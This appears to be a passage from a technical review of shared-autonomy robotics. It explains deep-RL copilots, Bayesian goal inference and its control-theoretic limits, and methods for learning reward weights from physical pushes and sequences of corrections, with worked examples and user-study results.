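Both designs need a list of goals and a model of how people steer. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses neither. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns which actions lead to more reward. The paper's software "copilot" receives the person's control input as another sensor reading, alongside the state of the vehicle, and learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action. Part of the reward is for things everyone wants, such as not crashing, and the rest comes at the end of an attempt and depends on whether it succeeded. If leftward inputs tend to come before successful landings on the left, the copilot can learn to respond to them without representing a goal.

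The copilot discards the actions it rates as much worse than the best one, then takes whichever of the rest is closest to what the person asked for. It doesn't always take its highest-rated action because people steer badly when a machine ignores their input. A tolerance setting controls how many actions it discards. At 0, the copilot always takes its own highest-rated action, and at 1 it always does what the person asked for.

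Reddy and colleagues tested this on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags that the copilot can't see. In simulation, the copilot alone landed successfully 2.6 per cent of the time, a simulated pilot with slow reactions 15 per cent, and the two together 28.7 per cent. The simulated pilot crashed 75 per cent of the time alone and 18.6 per cent with the copilot. Twelve human players then flew 30 attempts with the copilot and 30 without it. All of them succeeded more often and crashed less often with help. With help, they also succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but crashed more often.

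In a smaller test, four people landed a real drone on a pad with its camera facing one of four objects. The copilot was given the pad's location but not the object the person had in mind. People tended to turn the camera first and then leave most of the flying to the copilot.

The copilot needs no list of goals, but a person still has to judge the results. In the drone test, an experimenter who knew the right object pressed a button after each success. The method also needs hundreds of practice attempts, though most can be run in simulation without a person. When the researchers gave the copilot a list of goals and a roughly correct model of the pilot, Bayesian inference worked better than learning from the raw inputs. There is therefore little reason to leave out the list when the possible goals are obvious, as with two cups in plain view.

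### When the person changes their mind

Suppose the person has steered towards the left cup for a while and then notices that it is dirty. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, show why the arm will be slow to follow them to the other cup. They treat the assistance as a machine that the person has to operate, and study it with control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

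$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + v_t$$

For two cups, $\ell_t$ can stand for the logarithm of the odds and $v_t$ for the evidence from the latest input. Engineers call this kind of system a pure integrator. It adds up all its past inputs at full weight, so a steady input drives the total up without limit. To reverse the arm's belief, the person has to give as much evidence for the new goal as they already gave for the old one.

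After three leftward inputs, the odds are 8 to 1 that the person wants the left cup. Each rightward input halves the odds, so three make them even and a fourth makes the right cup more likely. After twenty leftward inputs, the odds are about a million to one, and it takes twenty rightward inputs to make them even. Under Gopinath and Argall's blending rule, the gripper would keep moving left through the first eighteen of these, even though the person was pushing fully right. At ten inputs a second, it would move the wrong way for 1.8 seconds.

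Aronson and Short's remedy is to let old evidence leak away:

$$\ell_t = k\,\ell_{t-1} + v_t$$

With $k = 0.8$, each step keeps only 80 per cent of the earlier total. However long the person in the example steers left, the odds never rise above 32 to 1, and four rightward inputs are enough to favour the right cup. But this also lowers the probability of the left cup when the person hasn't changed their mind. Three leftward inputs now give a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.89.

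A Bayesian system can also allow for a small chance, at every step, that the goal has changed. In 500 trials that Gopinath and Argall simulated with changing goals, such a system identified the goal correctly 87 per cent of the time. Their own method, which gradually returns to treating all goals as equally likely whenever the person stops steering, did equally well. An older method was correct 59 per cent of the time.

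Changing one's mind is harder still when the joystick's effect depends on the system's estimate of the user's goal. In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020), the joystick first selects a cup and then, once confidence in that goal is high, adjusts how the arm reaches for it. Simulated users who headed for the wrong cup for long enough couldn't switch, because no joystick movement would now send the arm to the other one. Training the system to keep other goals accessible solved the problem.

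*GUIDER 2.0* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect the change of mind directly. A neural network checks the last three seconds of the robot's motion for signs that the person has turned towards something else. If it finds them and the motion no longer supports the old target, the system lowers the probability it assigns to that target. The network was trained on 175,000 simulated trajectories, in which a language model chose the new targets. On simulated test data, it caught 96.9 per cent of changes of destination for a mobile base, and 99.1 per cent of changes of target for an arm, within half a second. The gains on a real robot were more modest. In 20 recorded episodes, the new version settled on the right target earlier than the previous version 65 per cent of the time, and 1.73 seconds earlier on average across all 20. If the detector is too sensitive, the assistance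 may swing back and forth between two objects when the person's motion is ambiguous.

Aronson and Short also found limits on what a person can make the arm do. In their simplified version of hindsight optimization, the person's inputs change only the probabilities of the goals, and the arm heads for the goals' weighted average. The person is in effect moving an invisible target point between the cups, and no input can make the arm back away from both. They compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control, and suggest that it may explain why people were dissatisfied with a system that made them faster. The result is mathematical, and they haven't yet tested it on users. The 2015 system also penalised the arm for departing from the person's command, so people probably had more direct control over it than the analysis implies.

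### Prompting the person for more telling inputs

Some inputs are better evidence of the goal than others. If one cup is on the left and another is on the right, a sideways input indicates which one the person wants, while a forward input doesn't. If the joystick is in the mode for moving up and down, the person can steer for several seconds without providing any useful evidence. Gopinath and Argall's system can therefore choose the control mode itself, a technique they call intent disambiguation. It simulates a movement along each direction, predicts how the probabilities of the goals would change, and selects the mode in which those probabilities would differ most.

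Eight people tried this with the joystick and the headrest. They either reached for one of five objects or poured out a cup and put it down in a particular place. They could switch modes themselves or press a button to let the system choose, and they had to press that button at least once in each trial. With the headrest, the system significantly reduced the number of button presses. With the joystick, people switched modes themselves less often, but their requests for help offset this reduction.

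The other results are less encouraging. Tasks took about as long with the system as without it, and people succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with it, compared with 94 of 96 without it. Most participants preferred having it, but only half found it user-friendly. The system took 2 to 2.5 seconds to choose a mode, and people often switched away from that mode without using it. Gopinath and Argall suspect that participants didn't understand how their own movements could help the arm work out the goal.

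### How much control people want to keep

An experiment in which the arm didn't have to guess the user's goal suggests that accuracy isn't enough to prevent people's complaints. Farhadi and colleagues favor the natural explanation that the arm sometimes guesses wrong. They argue in their review that help based on accurate inference feels like an extension of the user's will.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer a robot arm towards a can with a joystick. The arm already had the can's position and combined their input with its own command to go straight there. The researchers varied the arm's share of control from 0 to 1 without telling participants the setting, then asked whether the arm had moved as they wanted and whether they felt they were causing the movement. As the arm's share rose, its path became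 shorter and people felt less in control (the correlation between path length and sense of control was 0.52). Some people still gave ratings above neutral when the arm's share was high, so a shorter path and a sense of control don't always conflict.

Collier and colleagues explain the result with a theory from cognitive science that people feel in control when the outcome of an action matches what they expected. Someone who pushes the joystick left expects the gripper to go left. If it goes diagonally, they notice the mismatch, even if the diagonal leads to the can they want.

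In a second part of the experiment, participants set the arm's share themselves with a dial. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54 per cent of trials and around 1 in 20 per cent, and people turned the help off completely in about 5 per cent. In two thirds of trials, they kept the same setting throughout. The dial started each trial at 0.5, which may have drawn people towards that setting, so the figures are weak evidence of what they would choose without a default. The participants were also general volunteers, not people who depend on such an arm. Collier and colleagues cite an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, who were more satisfied on average with manual control than with full automation, although manual control took them more effort.

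Sometimes the robot has a good reason to resist the person's steering. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), a person uses a joystick to guide a robot arm towards an unstable grasp that makes the task fail. A robot designed only to finish the task would ignore the joystick, so the robot in the paper also estimates how likely the person is to switch to a goal that the robot indicates.

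### What a list of goals leaves out

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the robot's list, even if the person wants none of them. In *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021), a person reaches for a drawer, but the robot's list contains only a notepad and a roll of tape. The robot interprets the start of the movement as a reach for the notepad and tries to go there. When the person turns towards the drawer, their commands conflict with the robot's and the arm gets stuck. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) addresses this by checking how well the most likely goal explains the person's inputs. If it explains them badly, the arm returns control to the person.

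When the goal is on the list, the person could often have named it. Saying "the left one" while steering would identify the goal at once, whereas three joystick inputs give it a probability of 0.89. In their 2017 paper, Javdani and colleagues give two reasons for not asking people to state their goals. Many goals lie on a continuum, such as where to put something down or how large a bite of food to cut, and earlier research suggests that people and robots work together less well when people have to state their goals. Some users of assistive arms also can't speak clearly. These are good reasons to infer goals from steering, but only the argument about continuous goals suggests that steering can convey something that words can't. In the experiments described here, the goals were nearly always distinct things people could have named, such as a canteen, a bite of food or a landing site.

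Goal inference also discards much of the information in a person's steering. In the 2015 system, an object could have many acceptable grasps (16 for a ball), and the model assumed that the person didn't mind which one the arm used. Other shared-control systems let people adjust how the robot does a task. *Informing Real-time Corrections in Corrective Shared Autonomy Through Expert Demonstrations* (Hagenow, Senft and colleagues, 2021), for example, gives an operator control over the force and speed of a robot that is sanding a surface. Suppose the person with the joystick swings a full cup wide of a laptop on the way to the table. A system that infers only goals will treat the detour as clumsy steering, or as a sign that the person wants to go somewhere else. To learn that they want to keep drinks away from the laptop, it would have to infer a reward function.

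## Inferring how a task should be done from a push

A robot that infers only a destination can choose from a short list, but one that infers how someone wants a task done must estimate the weights in a reward function, which can take any value. In 2017 Bajcsy and colleagues published a method for inferring those weights from pushes on a robot arm while the arm is still moving, and Losey and colleagues set out the derivation more fully in 2021. Earlier methods also learned reward functions from corrections, but applied them to the next attempt. With the 2017 method, a push on the coffee arm changes how it carries the mug for the rest of the same trip.

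### The push as evidence about hidden weights

The method starts from the assumption that the person has definite weights $\theta$ in mind and that the robot can't observe them. The robot's aim is to collect as much of the following reward as it can over the whole task:

$$r = \theta\cdot\phi(x) - \lambda\lVert u_h\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the arm's state (the positions and velocities of its joints), and $\phi(x)$ lists the features in that state, each scaled between 0 and 1. The first term is the weighted sum of features from the coffee example, applied to one instant instead of a whole path. In the second term, $u_h$ is the torque the person's hand adds at the joints, and $\lambda$ sets how much their effort counts. Because the effort is squared, pushing twice as hard quadruples the penalty. Without this penalty, an arm could score well by letting the person do the work.

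Engineers call this a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in which a system has to act well while part of the situation is hidden from it. A push is unusual evidence about the hidden part because it also moves the arm and lowers the reward.

To use a push as evidence, the robot needs to know how likely each push is for each set of weights. Bajcsy and colleagues use the noisily rational model:

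$$P(u_h\mid x,u_r;\theta)=\frac{e^{Q(x,\,u_r+u_h;\,\theta)}}{\int e^{Q(x,\,u_r+\tilde u;\,\theta)}\,d\tilde u}$$

$Q$ is the total reward from now on if the hand's torque is added to the motors' torque $u_r$ and the arm moves optimally afterwards. The denominator sums over every push the person could have made. A downward press starts a better motion if the person wants the mug low and a worse one if they want it high, so the press makes it more probable that they want it low. The robot could then apply Bayes' rule to the weights, as a shared-control system does to two cups.

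Solving this problem exactly would give the best possible response to a push, but it would take far too long. Losey and colleagues note that the solvers of the time couldn't find an exact solution within a second, even for a toy problem with a four-number state. A seven-joint arm has fourteen numbers for its joint positions and velocities alone, and it has to respond while the person is pushing. The method therefore relies on several approximations.

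### Simplifying the problem

The robot plans as if it will learn the true weights at the next time step, an assumption similar to the one in hindsight optimization. This separates learning from moving, so the robot can plan its motion as if nobody will touch it and update its estimate of the weights whenever somebody does. It also means that the robot never moves in order to learn more about the weights.

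This robot keeps only its single best guess at the weights, called the maximum a posteriori estimate, whereas a full Bayesian learner would keep a probability for every possible set of weights. The robot therefore has no record of how uncertain that guess is, and its planner treats a weight inferred from one clumsy push the same as one inferred from ten consistent pushes.

Even with one guess, calculating $Q$ means working out the best action in every state the arm might reach. The robot instead plans the single path that scores best under its current weights and follows it with impedance control. To interpret a push, it turns the push into a whole path that the person might have had in mind and uses that path's score in place of $Q$.

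The technique for doing this came from *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017). When someone pushed the robot, it bent the next stretch of its planned path in the direction of the push, then rejoined the original plan after a fixed interval, so people didn't have to guide it constantly. The robot had no reward function and learned nothing about preferences. In tests on a haptic device (a motorised handle that pushes back), people used less force and moved better than with impedance control alone.

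Bajcsy and colleagues treat the bent path as an estimate of what the person intends. If $\xi_r$ is the robot's planned path, the intended path is

$$\xi_h=\xi_r+\mu A^{-1}U_h$$

$U_h$ contains the push at the current moment and zeros at all other times. The number $\mu$ sets how far a given push bends the path, and the matrix $A$ ties each point on the path to its neighbours, which determines the shape of the bend. Without $A$, only the point under the hand would move, leaving a spike in the path.

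Suppose the planned path has five points, all 32 centimetres above the table, with the two ends fixed. For the version of $A$ that keeps changes in velocity small, the calculation for the three points in between is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\1\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

A press that lowers the middle point by 18 centimetres therefore lowers the points on either side by 9. The intended path passes through heights of 23, 14 and 23 centimetres, an average of 20.

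The person never showed the robot this path, so the inference is only as good as the rule for bending the planned path. A different $A$ would give a different intended path for the same push. Losey and O'Malley also assume that the plan's overall timing is correct, so a task takes just as long after a deformation as before it. This kind of bend is a poor way to represent the preference of someone who holds the arm back because it is moving too fast. Bajcsy and colleagues accept that preferences about timing would need a different approach.

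### The update rule

Once the robot has an intended path, the noisily rational model applies to paths instead of torques. An intended path is more likely the better it scores under the person's weights, and less likely the further it is from the robot's plan, since moving the arm further takes more effort. To turn these scores into probabilities, the robot would have to add them up over all possible paths. Bajcsy and colleagues avoid this sum with Laplace's method, which replaces a difficult function with a simple bell curve around one point, in this case the robot's planned path. The result is

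$$P(\xi_h\mid\xi_r,\theta)\approx e^{\theta\cdot(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r))-\lambda\lVert\xi_h-\xi_r\rVert^2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the total of each feature along a path. The exact calculation would compare the intended path with the average of all the paths that somebody with those weights might have pushed towards. The approximation compares it only with the robot's own plan. As a result, a given push changes the weights by the same amount even if the current weights already predicted it.

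The method also assumes that pushes are independent of one another given the weights. The robot can therefore process each push as it arrives, but it can miss the overall intent of a sequence, such as a lift over an obstacle followed by a press back down. Later work on sequences of corrections relaxed this assumption.

The best guess after several pushes is then the $\theta$ that maximises

$$\sum_t \theta\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi_h^t)-\Phi(\xi_r^t)\big)-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

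The last term comes from the robot's prior belief that the weights are close to its starting guess $\theta_0$. The penalty on effort has disappeared because it doesn't depend on $\theta$. Setting the derivative to zero gives a rule that the robot can apply one push at a time:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

The new weights are the old weights plus a learning rate times the difference in features between the intended and planned paths. The weight on a feature goes up if the intended path has more of it than the planned path, and down if it has less.

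For the coffee arm, take two features. Table closeness runs from 0 at 40 centimetres above the table to 1 at the surface, and cup tilt runs from 0 for upright to 1 for a tilt of 20 degrees. Any part of the path that the push doesn't bend is the same in both paths and cancels out, so only the bent stretch matters. On that stretch, the robot's path has an average closeness of 0.2 (32 centimetres) and an average tilt of 0.9 (18 degrees). The intended path scores 0.5 (20 centimetres) and 0.8 (16 degrees), because the press also turned the cup slightly. If both weights start at 0 and the learning rate is 1, the update is

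$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}+1\times\left[\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.8\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.9\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\-0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The robot's weights now reward being close to the table and mildly penalise tilt. Under these weights, its old path scores $0.06-0.09=-0.03$, and the intended path scores $0.15-0.08=0.07$. The person may have cared only about height, but the rule cannot distinguish an intended change in tilt from a side effect. For this reason, a 2018 variant changes only one weight per push.

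After each update, the robot plans a new path from the start of the task, even though part of the task is over. If it planned from wherever the person had moved the arm, the arm would never resist, and the person couldn't feel where the robot was planning to go or judge whether it needed another push.

### What happens at the second table

The new plan is whichever path scores best under the new weights, not the old path as bent by the push. It can therefore differ from the old plan in places the person never touched.

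In the example, the arm started out preferring the shortest path, which is why it carried the mug at 32 centimetres. Suppose that lowering the mug by an amount $d$ on the closeness scale now costs $d^2/2$ in extra path length. Wherever there is a table underneath, the arm gains $0.3d$ from being closer to it, so it maximises

$$0.3d-\frac{d^2}{2}$$

The best value is $d=0.3$, or 12 centimetres. The arm will carry the mug at 20 centimetres over the table where the person pressed. If its planned route later crosses a second table at 32 centimetres, it will lower the mug to 20 there as well. A robot that only bends its path will have rejoined the old plan by then and will cross the second table at 32 centimetres, so the person has to press again at that table and every one after it.

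The weights apply to tables in general only because an engineer defined the feature as closeness to any table. If the feature had been height above this particular table, the arm would have learned nothing about other tables. Bajcsy and colleagues also left open when a robot should reuse the weights for a new task, where the person might want something else.

The result also depends on the learning rate. With a rate of 2, the same press gives closeness a weight of 0.6, and the arm goes down to 8 centimetres. Someone who wanted 20 centimetres would then have to push it back up.

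In a simulation, Losey and colleagues compared a robot that learned from corrections with one that only deformed its path in response to them. A point moving in a plane represented a robot carrying a cup of coffee, and a simulated person wanted it to stay away from a laptop. The person guided the robot back whenever it strayed too far from the path they wanted. The learning robot followed that path unaided after four corrections. The other robot improved a little with each correction, but needed more corrections and more total effort.

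They used a similar simulation to measure how much some of the approximations hurt performance. They compared a robot using the fast rule with a slower one that kept a full probability distribution over the weights, and scored both by regret, which is how far a path falls short of the best one by the person's own standard. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, the normalised regret was 0.62 for the fast robot and 0.55 for the slower one. Losey and colleagues call this difference negligible next to the gap between either robot and one that doesn't learn.

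That comparison shows only part of what is lost. The slower robot also planned as if it would know the weights at the next step, so the simulation can't show what a robot would gain by experimenting. The simulation had one unknown weight, and the slower robot considered only two values for it, 0 and 1. The gap could be much larger with many features, but the full calculation then takes too much computation to run as a comparison.

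### Corrections that are only improvements

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) proposed the update rule before this derivation, in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, for systems such as search engines. A user who clicks on the second and fourth search results reveals a better order, with those two at the top, though probably not the best possible one. In coactive learning, the system assumes only that the user's version is better than its own. It adds the features of the user's version to its weights and subtracts the features of its own version.

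They measure the quality of feedback by how much of the gap it closes. If $U$ is the user's true score, $y$ the system's proposal, $\bar y$ the user's version and $y^*$ the best possible answer, then feedback is $\alpha$-informative if

$$U(\bar y)-U(y)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(U(y^*)-U(y)\big)-\xi$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, not the earlier learning rate. The amount by which feedback falls short of the standard is $\xi$ (a number here, not a path). Suppose the mug is at 32 centimetres, the person wants it at 10, and their score rises steadily as it comes down. A press to 21 centimetres closes half the gap, so $\alpha$ is 0.5.

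Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the average regret over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{2R\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt T}+\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t$$

where $w_*$ is the user's true weights and $R$ is a limit on the size of the features. The proof is short. Each proposal was the best one under the system's weights at the time, so the user's version scored no higher under those weights. It follows that the weights can't grow longer than $2R\sqrt T$. But every real improvement pushes them further in the direction of $w_*$, so the improvements can't add up to more than $2R\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt T$. If the user is still closing a fixed fraction of the gap each time, the gaps must on average be shrinking.

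Weak corrections therefore work, but slowly. Someone who closes only a tenth of the gap each time needs up to a hundred times as many rounds as someone who always gives the perfect answer to get the same guarantee. Random errors do little harm, because a version of the theorem requires corrections to be improvements only on average. A consistent bias does more harm. If people regularly pull the mug towards themselves while trying to lower it, more corrections don't shrink the second term.

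In a study of 16 students using Google, Shivaswamy and Joachims found that the order of results implied by the students' clicks was better than the original order for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent. However, clicking on a link is easier than moving a seven-joint arm, so the ratio of better to worse results may be lower for pushes.

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) brought coactive learning to robot arms in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*. The fuller account is in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016). Their robots planned a path, such as moving a knife across a grocery checkout, and showed it in a simulator before carrying it out. The user could pick a better path from a ranked list. On Baxter, a two-armed robot, they could also take hold of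 the wrist, which made the arm feel light, and move one point of the path to a better place.

The researchers compared coactive learning with a method that used the same feedback but treated each correction as the ideal path. They scored each method on how well it ranked paths that experts had rated, with 1 as a perfect score. Coactive learning scored 0.89 on checkout tasks and 0.85 on household tasks, while the other method scored 0.45 and 0.54. Treating a partial fix as the ideal path seems to fill the training data with contradictions.

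In a small user study, five students trained Baxter on ten checkout tasks. On average, they spent 5.5 minutes on each task, making about three choices from the list and two corrections by hand. Each student continued until they were satisfied. They rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average.

Losey and colleagues point out that their rule is the same as the coactive one if the intended path is the robot's path with one point moved. They added a derivation from a model of how people push, and a way to learn during the motion instead of between attempts. The theorem is less reassuring in that setting because it describes an average over many rounds, while someone correcting how a robot arm carries a coffee mug has only a few seconds and wants the arm to get this trip right. The path the robot infers from a push may also be no better than its original path.

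### Testing the method on people

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, five men and five women, all with technical backgrounds. The robot was a seven-joint arm that carried a cup to a table in about 15 seconds. In one task it tilted the cup, in another it carried the cup too high, and in a third it passed over a laptop. Participants had to correct each fault by hand with as little pushing as possible.

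Everyone tried each task twice with each of two versions of the robot. Both versions yielded to pushes like a spring. One also updated its weights and planned a new path, while the other always returned to its original path. The researchers varied which version came first.

People used significantly less force ($F(1,116)=86.29$) and spent less time pushing ($F(1,116)=75.52$) with the learning robot. The path also came closer to the target ($F(1,116)=21.85$). All three results had $p<0.0001$. The $F$ value measures the difference between the robots relative to the ordinary variation in the data.

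Participants also rated each robot on a seven-point scale, on which higher is better:

| What participants rated | Robot that only yields | Robot that learns |
|---|---|---|
| It understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| It needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| It worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

Participants rated the learning robot much better on understanding, effort and collaboration, but no easier to predict ($p=0.82$), and a separate question about how surprising the robot's responses were also showed no significant difference. One participant said that if they pushed hard enough, the robot would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. A robot that always springs back is at least consistent, and people did slightly better with that robot on their second attempt, whereas practice made no difference with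 the learning robot. The learning robot's update may be simple, but a person holding the arm can't see the weights and has to guess what their push has changed.

The difference in force is less surprising than its size suggests. If an arm always returns to its old path, a person has to push for the whole trip to keep it on a better one, so almost any robot that remembered the push would have needed less force. Comparing the learning robot with one that deforms its path would have been a harder test, but the researchers did that only in simulation.

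The tasks also made the inference easy. In each one, the robot's reward function had two features, the speed of the motion and the feature the robot had wrong. The robot had only one weight to learn, so it could hardly attribute a push to the wrong cause. The measure of how close the path came to the target also covered only that feature, so it would have missed any damage to the rest of the motion.

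Bajcsy and colleagues chose the target paths themselves because they had no access to people's private preferences and needed a known standard to measure the robot against. Before each task, participants saw the robot's original path and the path they were supposed to teach it. The study therefore shows that people can use pushes to convey a target they have just been shown, but it didn't test whether they could convey a preference of their own, as the five students who trained Baxter had to do.

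### What came after

The method is nearly ten years old, and later researchers have replaced or extended most of its parts. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and Bajcsy, 2023) addresses the update rule, since fast approximate rules of this kind can become unstable when people push erratically or in a biased way. It treats the robot's guess about the weights as a system that changes over time and uses Lyapunov analysis, a standard way of proving that a system settles down, to find the conditions under which the guess converges on the true weights. It then modifies the rule so that the guess converges for a wider range of pushes. In simulations and a user study, the modified rule estimated people's weights more accurately than earlier rules did.

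Mehta and Losey replaced the list of features and the weighted sum with a reward function that is a neural network, which takes the robot's state and outputs a score. To train it on a correction, they generate many slightly different versions of the person's motion, using the same kind of smooth bending as before. The network learns to score the person's motion above both the robot's original motion and these variations. In a simulation where robots learned from demonstrations, corrections and rankings, the network performed about as well as a method given all the right features.

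Training against the variations brings back the assumption that the person's motion is better than everything close to it. Coactive learning assumed only that it was an improvement. When the tired person wanted the mug at 10 centimetres but stopped at 20, coactive learning would only teach the robot that 20 is better than 32. The network also learns that 20 is better than 18, which is wrong.

In November 2026, Wang and Fitzgerald returned to the weaker assumption, requiring only that a corrected motion score higher than the motion it replaced. They used 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot arm as it picked up objects and put them down. They tested how well weighted sums of features and small neural networks could infer where the person wanted the object to go, measuring the divergence between the inferred and true distributions of goals, where 0 is perfect. When the original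 and corrected motions were compared moment by moment, the divergence was 1.57 for the weighted sum and 0.07 for the network.

This suggests a limit of weighted sums, although the evidence concerns where to put an object, not how to carry it. A weighted sum can't represent a preference such as "close to the table, but not so close that it might hit something" unless an engineer has already built it into a feature. Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used their learned scores to control a robot, so it is unclear whether the better fit would save people any pushing. Their method also learns from the robot's behaviour before the person steps in, which the 2017 method ignores.

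Ngui and colleagues have people move objects instead of the robot's arm. They point out that some preferences concern objects and their properties, and that moving the arm is a poor way to express them. In their system, the robot repeats the same motion in a virtual scene while the person rearranges the objects until the motion becomes acceptable. If the person moves a laptop out of the way but not the cup beside it, the laptop must have been the problem. In such a scene, none of the researchers' models learned that only the laptop mattered when trained on arm movements, but one did when trained on edits to the scene. The researchers produced all the examples themselves and haven't yet tested the idea with users. Another line of work combines pushes with speech.

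Many current robots run on a learned policy and have no explicit reward function for a push to adjust. Singh designed an add-on controller for such robots. It searches only among the patterns of joint movement found in people's corrections, using success at the task as its measure. That suits a robot that keeps missing a hole with a peg. It wouldn't help the person with the coffee, because the mug reaches the table whether the arm carries it high or low, and a measure that records only its arrival would score both the same.

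## How robots misread corrections

The update rule assumes that the person intended everything a push changes, that each push can be interpreted separately, and that the robot's list of features is complete. When one of these assumptions is wrong, the robot can learn something the person didn't mean to teach, and the person then has to push again to undo it.

### When a push changes too much

When the person pressed on the coffee arm, the mug's closeness to the table rose by 0.3 and its tilt fell by 0.1, so the robot adjusted the weights for both. If the person only wanted the mug lower, the change in tilt was an accident. Such accidents are hard to avoid because pushing on one part of a seven-joint arm usually turns the gripper a little too.

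Losey and colleagues deal with this by assuming that a person means to change only one feature at any moment, which leaves the robot to work out which one. In principle, it could ask what a perfect correction of each feature would look like. A slightly higher weight on table closeness would give the robot a new best path, and the features of that path would differ from the old ones by certain amounts. For feature $i$, these amounts form the direction

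$$J_i=\frac{\partial \Phi(\xi_r)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The robot would then choose the feature whose direction best matches the change that the push produced. But it can't compute these directions fast enough while someone is pushing, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. That leaves a simple rule, which is to update the weight of the feature that changed most and leave the others alone:

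$$\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\-0.1\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

With a learning rate of 1, the weight on closeness goes from 0 to 0.3, as before, but the weight on tilt stays at 0. The person can still correct the tilt with another push, because the robot chooses which weight to update after each push.

The rule depends on how the engineer scales the features. In the example, closeness runs from 0 to 1 over 40 centimetres, so lowering the mug by 12 centimetres counts as 0.3. If the 0 to 1 range covered two metres, the same press would count as 0.06, less than the change in tilt, and the robot would have learned about tilt alone. Losey and colleagues therefore scale their features to be equally sensitive.

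The first test of the rule used a simulated person who wanted a cup of coffee closer to the table but tended to pull it towards their own body by mistake. A robot that updated every weight learned to come close to the person, who then had to undo this. It needed correcting at 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for a robot that updated one weight at a time. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two robots behaved identically.

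Twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, then tried both rules on a real arm carrying a cup. In one task the arm held the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers explained the rules and told participants which one the robot was using. When both weights were wrong, updating one weight at a time brought the final weights closer to the correct ones (p < 0.0001) and gave a better final plan. When only the height was wrong, this rule did better on the cup's angle but worse on its distance from the table (p < 0.001), which was what participants were trying to correct.

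Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule helps more when there is more to teach. Another possible reason for the poor result is that some presses turned the cup more than they lowered it. The robot would then have ignored the change in height, although height was all the person wanted to correct.

In both tasks, the robot that updated one weight at a time moved its weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants felt they had less to undo. But they didn't push for less time or with less force, and the arm's paths during the trials were about as good under either rule. The improvement was mostly in what the robot had learned by the end.

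### When several pushes belong together

Some preferences take more than one push to convey, and any one of those pushes can mislead by itself. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li et al.) describes two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of a table. The person wants the bag on the dry side and doesn't want the arms to squeeze or stretch it, but can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the dry side squeezes the bag, and then pushing the second arm restores its shape. A robot that looks only at the first push will infer that the person doesn't mind a squeezed bag.

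If the robot waits until the person has finished and learns from the final path, it learns too late to help with this bag. The final path can also be misleading, because the robot may have kept the right distance from an obstacle in one stretch and held the bag properly in another without doing both at once.

Li and colleagues instead score the whole series of pushes so far. For a candidate set of weights $\theta$, the score after $K$ pushes is

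$$D(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\delta^{K-i}R(\xi_i,\theta)-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert u_i\rVert^2$$

Here $u_i$ is the $i$th push and $\xi_i$ is the planned path after all the pushes up to that point. The number $\delta$ makes older paths count less, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for effort. The score includes the intermediate paths because people usually won't crush the groceries on the way to a good result.

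The robot then compares this score with $D^*(\theta)$, the highest score that anyone with those weights could have reached in the same number of pushes:

$$P(\text{pushes}\mid\theta)\approx e^{D(\theta)-D^*(\theta)}$$

If even the best possible series of pushes would have squeezed the bag for a moment, a brief squeeze is no evidence that the person doesn't care about the bag.

Suppose, for example, that effort is ignored and $\delta$ is 1. The first push brings the bag halfway to the dry side, for a progress score of 0.5, and squeezes it by 0.4. The second push brings progress to 1 and removes the squeeze. Someone who cares about the bag subtracts the squeeze from the progress, so their total is $0.1+1=1.1$. If that is the best total possible when pushing one arm at a time, the likelihood of these pushes is $e^0$, or 1. Someone who doesn't care about the bag scores the same pushes at $0.5+1=1.5$,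 but could have reached 1.8 by pushing the first arm further at the start. For them, the likelihood is $e^{-0.3}$, or 0.74, so the two pushes together suggest that the person cares.

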